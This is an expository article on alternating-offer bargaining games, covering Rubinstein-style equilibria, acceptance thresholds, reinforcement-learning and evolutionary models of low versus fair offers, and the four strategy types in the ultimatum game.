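# Learned bargaining agents in alternating-offer games: low offers, fair offers and acceptance thresholds under self-play

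## The alternating-offer game, its equilibrium and the four strategy types

In the game theory model of alternating-offer bargaining, two players divide a fixed amount by taking turns to propose a split. The player who receives a proposal can accept it, which ends the game, or reject it and make the next proposal. Ingolf Ståhl in 1972 and Ariel Rubinstein in 1982 gave the game its standard mathematical treatment, and economists have since used it in models of markets where traders negotiate in pairs. Researchers also use it to study learning agents, which are programs that play each other many times and adjust what they offer and accept according to what they earned. In some pairs, one agent ends up taking nearly everything, while other pairs split evenly. What perfectly rational players would do depends on the rules, so the common reading of the lopsided result as rational and the even split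 as learned cooperation can be right under some rules and wrong under others.

### How a game runs

Two agents divide a pie of size 1. The agent making the current offer is the proposer and the other is the responder, and they swap roles after each rejection. An offer is the share the responder would get, so an offer of 0.1 leaves the proposer 0.9. The responder's simplest rule is an acceptance threshold, the smallest offer it will accept.

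Each rejection usually shrinks the pie, multiplying it by the game discount, δ. At δ = 0.9, a tenth of what is left disappears each time. Many versions also have a deadline. If the two sides haven't agreed by then, both receive the conflict deal, which is usually worth zero but can be a penalty. In *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chang (2020) trained neural networks with a deadline of 20 rounds and a standard reward of −1 for missing it. With a deadline of one round, the game becomes the ultimatum game, which has a single offer and a single answer. Some versions, such as the one in *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), draw the first proposer at random.

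Suppose A and B have three rounds and δ = 0.9. A opens with an offer of 0.2. B has a threshold of 0.4 and rejects, so the pie shrinks to 0.9. B then offers A 0.4 of what remains, which is worth 0.36. A wants half and rejects, so the pie shrinks to 0.81. In the last round A offers B 0.3 of the remaining pie, worth 0.243. If B keeps to a threshold of 0.4, both get nothing. If B accepts, B gets 0.243 and A gets 0.567. Each then gets more than the offer they rejected earlier, although the two rejections destroyed 0.19 of the pie. The theory of the game is largely about B's last decision and whether A could have foreseen it.

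### The game with one round

Backward induction is the usual way to solve this kind of game. It starts by finding what the player making the last decision would choose, then moves back one decision at a time, taking the later choices as known. The method assumes that each player wants as much pie as possible and does not care what the other player gets.

In the ultimatum game, the responder decides last and gets nothing by rejecting, so it accepts any positive offer. The proposer can foresee this and gain by halving any positive offer, for example from 0.1 to 0.05, so zero is the only offer it cannot improve on. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) prove in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* that the game has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by deviating at any point of the game, including points that play never reaches. In this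 equilibrium, the proposer offers nothing and the responder accepts every offer.

The odd result that a responder accepts an offer of zero comes from assuming a perfectly divisible pie. Osborne and Rubinstein find two subgame-perfect equilibria when the pie consists of K indivisible units. In one, the proposer still offers nothing. In the other, the responder refuses an offer of nothing, since refusing leaves it no worse off, so the proposer offers one unit. With ten units, this is an offer of 0.1, the low offer in several of the learning experiments.

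Most people do not play this way. In data cited by Osborne and Rubinstein, about half of some 19,000 students proposed an even split of an imagined $100, and only about 11% offered $0 or $1. *Ultimatum game* (Aleksanyan, Allahverdyan and Bardakhchyan, 2023) reports that in experiments for money, proposers offered around 30–40% of the sum and responders tended to reject offers below 20–25%.

### More rounds

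A second round turns the result upside down. Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, a set of lecture slides, solves this case step by step. If the responder rejects the opening offer, the responder becomes the proposer of a one-round game and takes the whole of the remaining pie, which is worth δ. The responder therefore accepts an opening offer of δ or more and rejects anything less. The opening proposer gets nothing after a rejection, and so offers exactly δ and keeps 1 − δ. At δ = 0.9 the equilibrium offer is 0.9, and the player who moves first ends up with a tenth of the pie. (The responder has to accept at exactly δ. If acceptance began just above it, the proposer would look for the smallest number greater than δ, and there is none.)

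The same step works for any number of rounds. Write x(n) for the share that the first proposer keeps when n rounds remain. A responder who rejects becomes the first proposer in a game of n − 1 rounds over a pie of size δ, and can expect δ·x(n − 1) from it. The proposer offers just that much:

x(n) = 1 − δ·x(n − 1), with x(1) = 1.

For δ = 0.9 this gives the following values.

| Rounds | First proposer keeps | Opening offer |
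|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.181 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.163 |
| 10 | 0.343 | 0.657 |
| 20 | 0.462 | 0.538 |
| No deadline | 0.526 | 0.474 |

The share swings because the player who proposes in the last round can take everything that is left by then. This is the first proposer if the number of rounds is odd and the other player if it is even. The swings get smaller as rounds are added because less is left to take at the end. Solving the recursion gives x(n) = (1 − (−δ)ⁿ)/(1 + δ). For δ below 1, δⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the share approaches 1/(1 + δ). At δ = 0.9 it shrinks slowly enough that a deadline of 20 rounds still leaves the second player slightly ahead.

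Without discounting (δ = 1), the recursion alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and Osborne and Rubinstein prove that whoever proposes last gets the entire pie in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, however long the game. So a large number of rounds does not by itself bring the players near an even split; discounting also has to reduce the last proposer's advantage. If δ is above 1, the pie grows and the recursion no longer applies, because a responder may expect more from waiting than the whole of the present pie.

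For δ below 1, the equilibrium also has no delay. The opening offer matches what the responder could get by waiting, the responder accepts it, and none of the pie is lost to delay. Two trained agents who settle only after several rounds have departed from this equilibrium, even if they reach the split it predicts.

### Rubinstein's result

Without a deadline, backward induction has no last decision to start from. Rubinstein (1982) nevertheless solved the game for players who may differ in patience. Each round of delay multiplies the value of an agreement by δ₁ for player 1 and by δ₂ for player 2. If δ₁ and δ₂ are equal, this is equivalent to a pie that shrinks by that factor each round.

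Let x be the share that player 1 keeps when player 1 proposes, and y the share that player 2 keeps when player 2 proposes. Each proposer offers exactly what the other could get by rejecting and proposing in the next round:

1 − x = δ₂·y and 1 − y = δ₁·x.

Solving the pair gives x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), and the responder receives the rest, δ₂(1 − δ₁)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

It is fairly easy to check that these strategies form an equilibrium. More surprisingly, no other subgame-perfect equilibrium exists, and Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, gives a short proof. The proof bounds the best and worst payoffs each player could get as proposer in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. Player 2 would accept anything above δ₂ times player 2's best payoff as next proposer, so player 1 can secure at least the remainder. Player 2 would refuse anything below δ₂ times the corresponding worst payoff, which limits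 the most player 1 can get. The same bounds hold with the players exchanged. Substituting one player's bounds into the other's shows that player 1's best and worst payoffs both equal the value of x above.

Each player's share depends heavily on how patient the two players are. With δ₁ = 0.9 and δ₂ = 0.8, player 1 proposes first and keeps 0.714. If the two discount factors are swapped, player 1, still proposing first, keeps only 0.357 and offers 0.643. When both players have the same discount factor δ, the proposer keeps 1/(1 + δ) and the responder gets δ/(1 + δ): 0.526 and 0.474 at δ = 0.9, and very nearly half each at δ = 0.99. As δ approaches 1, the split approaches the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over no deal. Here that product is x(1 − x), which is largest at one half. Lin and colleagues note that the alternating-offer model can match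 solutions derived from general axioms in this way, though only for certain parameter values.

A very low offer is the equilibrium of the one-round game, while a nearly even offer is the equilibrium of a long game between equally patient players. In both games, the players care only about their own payoffs and not about fairness, so the rules determine whether a low offer is rational.

A long game does not guarantee a fair split. Even with no deadline, two impatient players with δ = 0.1 would settle on an offer of 0.09. The right to make a counteroffer matters as much as patience does. Osborne and Rubinstein consider a game without a deadline in which only player 1 ever proposes. With discounting, player 1 takes the whole pie at once, even if player 2 is almost perfectly patient. Without discounting, every division of the pie and perpetual disagreement are all equilibrium outcomes. Rubinstein's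 split is also unique only under certain assumptions. Ray shows that uniqueness can fail with three or more players, and *Perfect equilibria in a negotiation model* describes cases with several equilibria, some with delays, when the players keep earning payoffs from a separate game while they disagree.

### Thresholds and non-credible threats

Most of these results depend on requiring subgame perfection. Nash equilibrium is the weaker and more familiar requirement that neither side can gain by changing its strategy while the other's stays fixed. The ultimatum game has a Nash equilibrium for every threshold. For example, suppose the responder accepts only offers of 0.4 or more, and the proposer offers 0.4. The proposer would get nothing by offering less, because the responder would refuse, and would keep less by offering more. The responder would get nothing by rejecting 0.4. The same argument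 works for any other threshold.

Such an equilibrium depends on the responder's plan to refuse 0.3, even though the responder would forfeit 0.3 by refusing. This plan is a non-credible threat, meaning a threat that would leave the player who makes it worse off if carried out. Nash equilibrium permits the threat because the proposer never offers 0.3, so the responder never has to carry it out. Subgame perfection requires the plan to be optimal even after an offer of 0.3, so it rules out the threat and, with it, all of these equilibria except the one at zero.

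Aleksanyan and colleagues describe the smallest version of the game, in which the proposer chooses between two offers. The payoffs for offers of 0.1 and 0.5 are as follows, with the proposer's listed first.

| | Responder accepts both offers | Responder accepts only 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer offers 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |
| Proposer offers 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

There is a Nash equilibrium in which the proposer makes a low offer and the responder accepts both low and fair offers. There is another in which the proposer makes a fair offer and the responder accepts only fair offers, but it depends on a non-credible threat to refuse low ones. As long as the proposer offers 0.5, the responder gets the same payoff whether or not it would refuse a low offer (bottom row of the table), so it can't learn from experience to drop the threat. Subgame perfection requires good decisions even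 at points that play never reaches. A learning algorithm gets no data from those points, so there is no general reason to expect it to find the subgame-perfect equilibrium rather than the other one.

Longer games also have many Nash equilibria. Ray shows that any division can be an equilibrium outcome if both players always propose it and refuse anything worse, since neither can then gain by switching strategy. Suppose the division is half and half and δ = 0.9. A responder who refuses an offer can expect half of a pie of 0.9 in the next round, which is 0.45. The threat to refuse 0.46 is therefore not credible, but refusing 0.44 is sensible. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, refusing any positive offer loses something. In Rubinstein's equilibrium at δ = 0.9 the threshold is 0.474, so a selfish responder should turn down 0.1. A trained agent's refusal can be called irrational or principled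 only after considering what the agent could expect next.

### How often a low offer has to succeed

Responders that are still learning seldom apply a sharp threshold. They accept some fraction of low offers, and the fraction decides what the proposer should do. In the one-round game an offer of 0.1 earns the proposer 0.9 if the responder accepts and nothing otherwise. If the responder always accepts an offer of 0.5, the low offer is the better choice when

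0.9·p > 0.5, or p > 5/9,

where p is the rate at which the responder accepts low offers. The break-even rate is about 56%. A responder therefore does not have to refuse every low offer to make fair offers worthwhile: refusing a little under half of them, anything more than 4 in 9, is enough. An offer of 0.3 would need acceptance 5 times in 7, since the proposer gains less from each success.

The 5/9 threshold depends on assumptions that matter for interpreting the experiments. An untrained responder may accept any offer, low or fair, half the time. Low offers then earn more on average than fair ones, 0.45 against 0.25, even though their acceptance rate is below 5/9, because the responder rejects fair offers just as often. A penalty for disagreement raises the threshold. In a one-round game with a conflict deal of −1, a low offer earns more than a fair one only if the responder accepts it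 more than 15 times in 19, or about 79% of the time.

Further rounds make low offers safer for the proposer, because a rejection no longer ends the game. Suppose δ = 0.9 and the proposer expects the other side to answer a rejected offer with a fair one, worth 0.45 after the shrinkage. A rejected low offer then loses the proposer only 0.05 compared with an immediate fair split, so trying a low offer first raises its expected payoff if such offers are accepted more than one time in nine.

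### The four types

An agent that plays both roles needs an offer for when it proposes and a threshold for when it responds. With only a low and a fair offer available there are four combinations, which Chang lists under the names that much of the literature uses:

- Rational: offers low and accepts low offers.
- Altruistic: offers high and accepts low offers.
- Fair: offers high and accepts only high offers.
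- Hardline: offers low and accepts only high offers. Chang remarks that researchers often leave this type out.

The label "rational" comes from the one-round ultimatum game. *Fairness versus reason in the ultimatum game* (Sigmund, Nowak and Page, 2000) applies it to the outcome that game theory suggests, in which the proposer offers as little as possible and the responder accepts. The label correctly describes the subgame-perfect equilibrium of that game, but it is misleading in a long game with patient players, where a selfish player offers nearly half and refuses an offer of 0.1.

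The other labels also imply motives that can't be inferred from the behaviour. An agent that offers half may be maximising its own payoff, either because its partners reject anything less or because it has found that low offers succeed less than 5 times in 9. The names are best read as shorthand for an offer and a threshold. Which type earns most depends on which types it meets, and the evolutionary experiments test this.

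The four types are also a simplification in games with several rounds, because a full strategy specifies an action after every possible sequence of offers and rejections. An agent might open with 0.1 and move to 0.5 as the deadline approaches, changing type within a single game. The networks Chang trained can do this because they receive the current round as an input.

### Learning against a learner

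Most of the agents in these experiments learn by reinforcement. They try actions and become more likely to repeat those that were rewarded. In self-play, an agent's opponent is itself, a copy of itself, or another agent that is learning at the same time, so researchers don't have to supply examples of good bargaining or write an opponent by hand. However, standard reinforcement learning methods assume that the environment stays the same while the agent learns, and an opponent that is also learning changes it.

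Q-learning, one of the oldest of these methods, shows the problem. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much it will earn by taking action a in situation s. After each step it moves the estimate towards the reward it received plus γ times the value of the best action in the next situation, where γ is the learning discount, the weight given to later rewards. In a fixed environment the estimates lead to the best policy. Chang points out that with two learners, treating the other agent as a passive part of the environment falsely assumes that the agents' actions do not influence each other. The alternative is to estimate a value for every combination of both agents' actions, which makes the values harder to update.

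When a responder accepts 80% of low offers, the proposer earns 0.72 on average from low offers and 0.5 from fair ones, so it shifts towards low offers. If the responder later drifts to accepting only 40%, low offers earn 0.36, but the proposer's estimate still reflects the earlier games and takes time to fall. Once the estimate has fallen and the proposer has switched to fair offers, the responder receives few low offers and has little reason to change how it treats them. Each agent's best action keeps changing because the other agent is also learning. Where they settle can depend on where they started and how fast each of them learns, which the experiments with simple reinforcement learners examine.

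In a one-round game, a responder offered 0.1 earns 0.1 by accepting and zero by rejecting, so the immediate reward always favors accepting. Rejecting can benefit the responder only in later games, once the proposer has learned to offer more, and an algorithm that scores each game separately does not credit that benefit to the rejection. With several rounds, the counteroffer comes within the same game, so the algorithm can learn that rejecting led to it.

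The weight an agent then gives the counteroffer depends on γ, the discount in its learning algorithm, which is easy to confuse with δ, the discount in the game's rules that shrinks the pie. An agent with γ = 0 considers only the immediate reward and will accept any positive offer, even in a game where waiting would earn it much more. If the algorithm applies γ once per round, an agent with γ = 0.5 in a game with δ = 0.9 values a counteroffer at 0.45 of its nominal amount. Two such agents that reached Rubinstein's equilibrium for a discount of 0.45 would settle on an offer of 0.31, whereas the equilibrium offer for the game's actual discount is 0.474. A low offer between trained agents may therefore result from a setting in the algorithm and have little to do with the game.

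### One policy that mixes, or many runs that differ

Reports of learned bargaining often give the proportions of low and fair offers, but the same proportions can arise in two ways. A single trained policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, may be random, offering 0.1 in some games and 0.5 in others. Or each training run may produce an agent that always makes the same offer, low in some runs and fair in others. Chang reports a policy of the first kind, in a game where the pie grows by 30% per round. By the final round, one trained agent made 47% low offers and 53% fair ones. If a researcher trained 100 pairs and found that 47 always offered 0.1 and 53 always offered 0.5, the percentages and the average offer, 0.312, would be the same.

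In the one-round game, a single mixed policy and a collection of separate runs would produce different payoffs. If the single policy mixes because the proposer is indifferent between its two offers, the responder must accept low offers 5 times in 9. About a fifth of all games then end without a deal, and the proposer averages 0.5 and the responder about 0.29. In the separate runs, the responder in each pair can settle into accepting the one offer it gets. Every game then ends in a deal, and proposers average 0.688 and responders 0.312.

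The explanations would differ too. Runs could end in different places because of their starting strategies, learning rates or luck in the first few games, for example. A single policy that mixes low and fair offers may be indifferent between them, but there are other possible explanations. If it stores its choices as probabilities and adjusts them in small steps, it will mix for some time because training is unfinished. It may also be alternating between a low phase and a fair phase, which an average over many games would show as a steady mixture. Chang's training curves are running averages, and their large dips mark short periods in which the proposer switched to fair offers. Telling these cases apart requires each run's offers at several points in training, along with the rate at which the responder accepted them.

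## Simple reinforcement learners in the ultimatum game

The simplest reinforcement learners have no model of their opponent and no concept of fairness. *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (Roth and Erev, 1995) simulated such agents in the ultimatum game and in two other games with equally lopsided subgame-perfect equilibria. The agents soon reached equilibrium in the other two games, but in the ultimatum game they mostly kept making substantial offers for thousands of rounds because proposers learned faster than responders.

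### Propensities

In the model, each player holds a positive number, called a propensity, for every action it can take. If q_k(t) is the propensity for action k in round t, the player chooses k with probability

p_k(t) = q_k(t) / Σ_j q_j(t).

If it plays k and earns x, the propensity for k grows by that amount,

q_k(t + 1) = q_k(t) + x,

and the others stay as they were. A rejection earns zero and so changes nothing. A proposer abandons a failing offer only because other offers succeed and crowd it out.

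Suppose the proposer chooses between offers of 0.1 and 0.5, the responder chooses between thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, and all four propensities start at 0.5. Three rounds might go as follows.

| Round | Offer | Threshold | Result | Chance of offering 0.1 next | Chance of threshold 0.1 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | No deal | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Deal | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Deal | 58% | 38% |

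In round 3 the proposer earns 0.9 and the responder 0.1. This makes the proposer 25 percentage points more likely to offer low again, but the responder only 4 points more likely to accept a low offer. Later rounds have less effect. Once a player's propensities sum to 100, even a payoff of 0.9 changes a probability by less than one percentage point.

### Why proposers learn first

A responder who rejects an offer of 0.1 loses 0.1, while the proposer loses 0.9. Suppose responders accept one low offer in five. Low offers then earn the proposer 0.18 on average, 0.32 less than the 0.5 from fair offers. If half of all offers are low, a responder with the low threshold earns 0.05 more per game than one with the high threshold. Once proposers have cut low offers to one in ten, that advantage falls to 0.01 per game, but a low offer still earns the proposer 0.32 less than a fair one. Roth and Erev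 use this difference in incentives to explain their result. They argue that proposers give up very low offers before responders learn to accept them, which leaves responders with little to learn from.

The difference in learning speed can also lead to low offers. If responders begin by accepting more than 5 in 9 low offers, the fast-learning proposer moves toward offering 0.1, so the outcome depends on the initial propensities. Roth and Erev used nine offers and nine thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9, and in one set of simulations they drew the initial propensities at random. When thresholds are spread evenly over that range, an offer of 0.1 succeeds one time in nine and an offer of 0.5 succeeds five times in nine. The even offer earns the proposer the most on average, with 0.4 and 0.6 just behind, so a random start favors offers near the middle.

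### Comparison with people

Roth and colleagues had earlier run the ultimatum game in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States. Each person played ten rounds in the same role, with a new opponent every time. In the first round, the most common offer was half in all four countries. By the tenth round it was still half in Slovenia and the United States, but it had fallen to 40% in Israel, and the most common offers in Japan were 40% and 45%.

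Roth and Erev estimated initial propensities from the first two rounds in each country and paired ten simulated proposers with ten simulated responders in rotation. The most common offer moved from 0.5 to 0.4 by about round 4 in the Israeli simulations, but typically had not moved after 1,000 rounds in the Slovenian simulations.

The data from those first two rounds suggest why. In both countries, responders refused offers of about 0.4 no more often than offers of half, so proposers could earn roughly a fifth more by offering 0.4. But Slovenian proposers started with a stronger habit of offering half, which they did 60% of the time, against 37% in Israel. They offered 0.4 only 20% of the time, against 28% in Israel. The Japanese case fits less well. Japanese responders refused 0.4 often enough to cancel most or all of the gain, and the simulated proposers usually stayed at half for hundreds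 of rounds, while the real ones moved away from it within ten.

The other two games show that the model can reach a lopsided equilibrium quickly. In the best-shot game, two players contribute in turn to a shared good, and only the larger contribution counts. In equilibrium, the first player contributes nothing and earns $3.70, while the second pays for everything and earns $0.42. People who knew both players' payoffs learned to play this way within ten rounds. In simulations that started from their early choices, the first player contributed nothing about 80% of the time by round 10. In the market game, several buyers bid for one seller's object, and bids rose almost to its full value with both human and simulated players.

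The best-shot game gives the second player about a tenth of the gains, much like an offer of 0.1 in the ultimatum game, but the first player's alternative is far worse. A first player who pays for the good earns only $0.42, so contributing nothing is better as long as the second player contributes more than about 11% of the time. In the ultimatum game with offers of 0.1 and 0.5, the low offer is better only if it is accepted more than 56% of the time. Second players in the best-shot game can therefore learn slowly without driving first players away from the equilibrium. In the market game, a buyer who bids low loses the object to a rival, regardless of what the seller would have accepted.

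Although the simulations closely match human behaviour, their starting behaviour comes from human data. They can therefore explain why fair offers persist, but not why people start with them.

### People who refuse and then ask for less

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1985) had people play a two-round game in which the pie shrank to a quarter of its size if the first offer was rejected, so the equilibrium opening offer was 0.25 of the original pie. People new to the game most often offered half. When those who had been responders became proposers in a second game, their offers clustered near 0.25. They seemed to have learned from their first game how little a responder could gain by waiting for the second round.

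Ochs and Roth (1989) found that some people rejected an offer and then proposed a split that gave them less money than they had just turned down, which is harder to attribute to inexperience. With δ = 0.5, for example, someone who refuses 0.3 and then proposes an even split of the remaining pie can get only 0.25. Ochs and Roth saw a similar pattern when they reanalysed earlier experiments, and suggested that the players cared about something besides money.

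If so, accepting 0.1 may be worth less to a person than the 0.1 it adds to a simulated responder's propensity, and practice may not stop people from refusing low offers. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, a later study with unequal discounting, found that learning and fairness both played a role. A model of short-sighted adjustment predicted fairly well whether opening proposals would be above or below the previous agreement, but to predict by how much, the researchers had to add a bias towards refusing unequal offers. Roth and Erev's simulations show that slow-learning responders are enough to keep offers substantial, but people may have other reasons as well.

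### Noise in the two roles

Roth and Erev's result came from simulation, whereas Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, derived a condition under which substantial offers last. They used replicator dynamics, equations in which a strategy's share of a population grows when the strategy earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less. They also added noise by having a small fraction of agents mistake the game for another one and choose at random.

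Their smallest version has offers of 0.5 and 0.25. Let x be the share of proposers who offer half and p the share of responders who would accept 0.25. The low offer is better for the proposer if p is above 2/3. With a pie of 4 to keep the numbers whole, the equations without noise are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 3p)

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − x).

The second line is never negative, so responders never become less willing to accept low offers. Their learning speed scales with 1 − x, the share of low offers. If proposers all switch to fair offers while p is still below 2/3, responders stop learning and the fair offers remain.

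Noise keeps a trickle of low offers coming, which might be expected to restore the subgame-perfect equilibrium. Let ε_P and ε_R be the noise levels of proposers and responders. Noise adds ε_P(½ − x) to the first line and ε_R(½ − p) to the second. When nearly all offers are fair and the noise is small, the first line balances at

1 − x = ε_P / (2(2 − 3p)).

These remaining low offers push p up, while the responders' own noise pulls it back towards one half. Putting this value of 1 − x into the second line shows where the two forces cancel:

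ε_R / ε_P = p(1 − p) / ((2 − 3p)(2p − 1)).

For p between 1/2 and 2/3, the right-hand side is at least 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8. If responders are less than 5.8 times as noisy as proposers, there is no balance and the population moves to low offers. Above that ratio, there is a stable state in which almost every offer is fair and between 50% and 59% of responders would accept a low one. Only the ratio matters, so both noise levels can be tiny. The low-offer equilibrium is also stable, and the starting point determines which one the population reaches.

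The ratio of 5.8 is specific to this pair of offers, but for offers of 0.1 and 0.5 the same calculation gives about 18. The break-even acceptance rate for those offers is 5/9, only slightly above the 50% that noise pulls responders towards, which leaves much less room for a balance. The result also depends on confused responders being equally likely to accept or refuse.

Gale and colleagues then computed a fuller game with a pie of 40 units and offers from 1 to 40, starting with every offer and threshold equally common.

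| Noise levels | Final offer, as a share of the pie |
|---|---|
| Responders noisier than proposers | 0.225 |
| Both equally noisy | 0.175 |
| Proposers 10 times as noisy | 0.05 to 0.075 |
| Proposers at least 100 times as noisy | 0.025, the lowest possible |

They argue that responders will be noisier than proposers because people pay less attention when less is at stake, and a responder facing low offers has little to lose. When they made noise fall as the stakes rose, responders ended up two to three and a half times as noisy as proposers, and the offer settled at 0.225 under all sixteen settings they tried.

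None of this produces an even split. Populations that started with offers of half the pie drifted down to 0.25. *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game*, a later analysis of this kind of model, finds that lower offers are easier to stabilise, partly because a proposer who keeps more of the pie loses more if the offer is rejected. Gale and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact figure of 0.225, which changes with the assumed noise. They suggest that people's higher offers come from norms formed in everyday bargaining, where power is usually less one-sided.

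### Learners that fall to the lowest offer

Other simple learners do go all the way down. De Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls (2014), in *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game*, let agents offer any share of the pie. Each agent was a continuous-action learning automaton, which keeps a bell curve over possible actions with mean μ and spread σ. It tries both the mean and a random draw x from the curve, compares the payoffs β(μ) and β(x), and moves the mean:

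μ ← μ + λ · (β(x) − β(μ))/σ · (x − μ)/σ.

The mean moved towards a draw that did better and away from one that did worse. The learning rate λ was 0.02, and a second rule adjusted the spread. The agent used one number as both its offer and its threshold.

The researchers made two relevant changes. If both trial actions ended in rejection, a proposer raised its number and a responder lowered its own, so responders learned directly from failure. They also capped the absolute value of the first fraction at 1 to prevent very large jumps. Once the spread is below a tenth of the pie, losses of 0.1 and 0.9 both reach the cap and can cause equally large steps. The cap therefore removes much of the difference in stakes that slows responders in Roth and Erev's model.

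The agents played in pairs along a network in which a few agents had many links, with 3,000 games per agent and 50 repetitions of each set-up. Half the learners started near 0.45 and half near zero. When all the agents were learners, they settled at about 0.001 within roughly 640 to 740 games each. De Jong and colleagues call this an artefact of the method, because two automata tracking each other tend to pull each other down. The low offers match the subgame-perfect equilibrium, but they are weak evidence that learning in general leads to it.

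To get fair offers, the researchers added agents that always offered 0.45 and refused anything less. In populations of 50, 200 and 500 with 30% fixed agents, the average strategy, including the fixed agents, rose only to between 0.26 and 0.29, and fewer than 60% of games ended in a deal. The researchers then let responders drop a partner who offered less than their threshold and link to one of that partner's neighbours. The average rose to 0.445, with deals in 81–87% of games. With this rewiring, even 10% fixed agents were enough to produce fair offers, partly because learners gathered around them. In one population of 100, a single agent ended up with 70 partners.

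### Does slow learning only delay low offers?

One objection to Roth and Erev is that their responders are just slow to learn. Accepting an offer of 0.1 always pays more than rejecting it, so with enough rounds responders should learn to accept it, and proposers should then offer less.

Roth and Erev's long runs support this for one version of their model, in which 5% of each payoff goes to neighbouring actions, so proposers keep trying offers slightly below their usual one. All propensities in this version also shrink by 0.1% per round, which keeps old payoffs from outweighing new ones. In another version, a player permanently discards any action whose probability falls below 1%. The table shows the most common offer after 100,000 rounds in 100 runs of each version.

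| Most common offer | Experimenting and forgetting | Discarding rare actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 80 | 17 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 19 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 18 |
| Above 0.5 | 0 | 18 |

When Roth and Erev continued five runs of the first version to a million rounds, the most common offer reached 0.1 in all five. The substantial offers in this version were therefore temporary, though they lasted a very long time. Experimentation without forgetting had much less effect, and after 100,000 rounds 0.1 was the most common offer in only 4 to 6 runs out of 100.

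With discarding, more time often cannot help, because the agents have stopped exploring. By round 100,000, 35 runs had settled on a single offer for good, and only three of those had settled on 0.1. Some of these endpoints are not Nash equilibria. In one run the proposer kept making a generous offer of 0.4, although the responder would usually have accepted 0.2, because the proposer had discarded 0.2 early on.

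The versions behaved much alike for roughly the first 10,000 rounds, far longer than any of the human experiments. Roth and Erev therefore argue that this middle period matters more than the long-run limit, since real markets rarely stay unchanged for even fifty repetitions. This is a good defence for a model of people, but a weaker one for software agents, which can play a million games with little computation.

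Gale and colleagues answer the objection differently. In their model, when populations started from an even mix of strategies, offers always paused between 0.175 and 0.225. Offers then fell towards zero if proposers were much noisier than responders, and otherwise stayed in that range. When offers stay there, learning has finished, so more time under the same equations changes nothing. Gale and colleagues expect rare large shocks to move a population to the subgame-perfect equilibrium eventually, but they think this would take too long to matter for experiments.

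Without noise, fair offers are less stable. In *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026) note that in the single-round game with a low and a fair offer, the low offer paired with the low threshold is evolutionarily stable, meaning that selection works against small groups that play differently. The fair offer paired with the high threshold is not evolutionarily stable. While all offers are fair, responders with the low threshold earn as much as those with the high one, so they can become more common until low offers earn more than fair ones.

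## Evolving populations and reputation in the two-offer ultimatum game

Sigmund and colleagues studied the game with two possible offers, low and fair, in a population of agents who play both roles. Each agent is one of four types: rational, altruistic, fair or hardline. The agents do not learn. Successful types spread, either because their members have more offspring or because others copy them. In the basic model, the population ends up with low offers. Fair offers can last if proposers sometimes find out what a responder has accepted before.

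### Payoffs of the four types

Each entry in the table is the row type's total payoff from two games against the column type, one as proposer and one as responder. The low offer is 0.1 and the high offer is 0.5.

| | Rational | Altruistic | Fair | Hardline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Altruistic | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hardline | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

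For example, a rational agent paired with an altruistic one keeps 0.9 as proposer and receives 0.5 as responder. When paired with a fair agent, it earns nothing as proposer because the fair agent refuses its offer of 0.1, but it still receives 0.5 as responder.

Sigmund and colleagues used the replicator equation,

dx_i/dt = x_i(f_i − f̄),

where x_i is the share of type i, f_i is its average payoff and f̄ is the average over the whole population.

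In a population of only rational and fair agents, where x is the rational share, rational agents earn x + 0.5(1 − x) and fair agents earn 0.5x + (1 − x). Rational agents earn more when x is above one half, so whichever type starts in the majority takes over. This boundary is a little below 5/9, the acceptance rate at which a low offer earns the proposer as much as a fair one, because rational responders also collect 0.1 from each other's low offers, which fair agents reject.

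In a population of rational agents and altruists, the rational agents always earn 0.4 more, so they take over from any starting share. Hardliners refuse each other's offers, so they earn nothing when they meet. They can coexist with altruists when 40% of the population is hardline, but a rational newcomer to that population earns 0.88 while everyone else earns 0.84. Since a rational agent does at least as well as a hardliner against every opponent, hardliners eventually disappear.

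### How altruists undo fairness

In a population of fair and altruistic agents, every offer is half and every responder accepts it. Both types earn 1, so their shares change only by chance. They differ once somebody offers 0.1, because the altruist takes it and the fair agent refuses. With x_A, x_F, x_R and x_H for the shares of the four types,

d/dt ln(x_A/x_F) = 0.1(x_R + x_H).

The right-hand side is never negative, so altruists become more common relative to fair agents whenever low proposers appear. Fair agents make low offers unprofitable by refusing them, and altruists benefit from this without bearing the loss from refusing.

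If altruists make up a share y of the population, a rational newcomer earns 1.4y + 0.5(1 − y), which exceeds 1 when y is above 5/9. Low offers then spread, and the altruists lose out to the rational agents who exploit them. Sigmund and colleagues conclude that the population always ends up entirely rational, even if it starts with a large fair majority.

This decline can take a long time. Suppose altruists make up 10% of the population and rational agents arrive as 1% of it. The rational agents die out, but they first raise the ratio of altruists to fair agents by about a quarter of one percent. At this rate, it would take several hundred arrivals to push altruists past 5/9 of the population. Chance can speed this up or reverse it, particularly in a small population. A simulation that ends with everyone offering half may therefore have stopped too early to show the decline.

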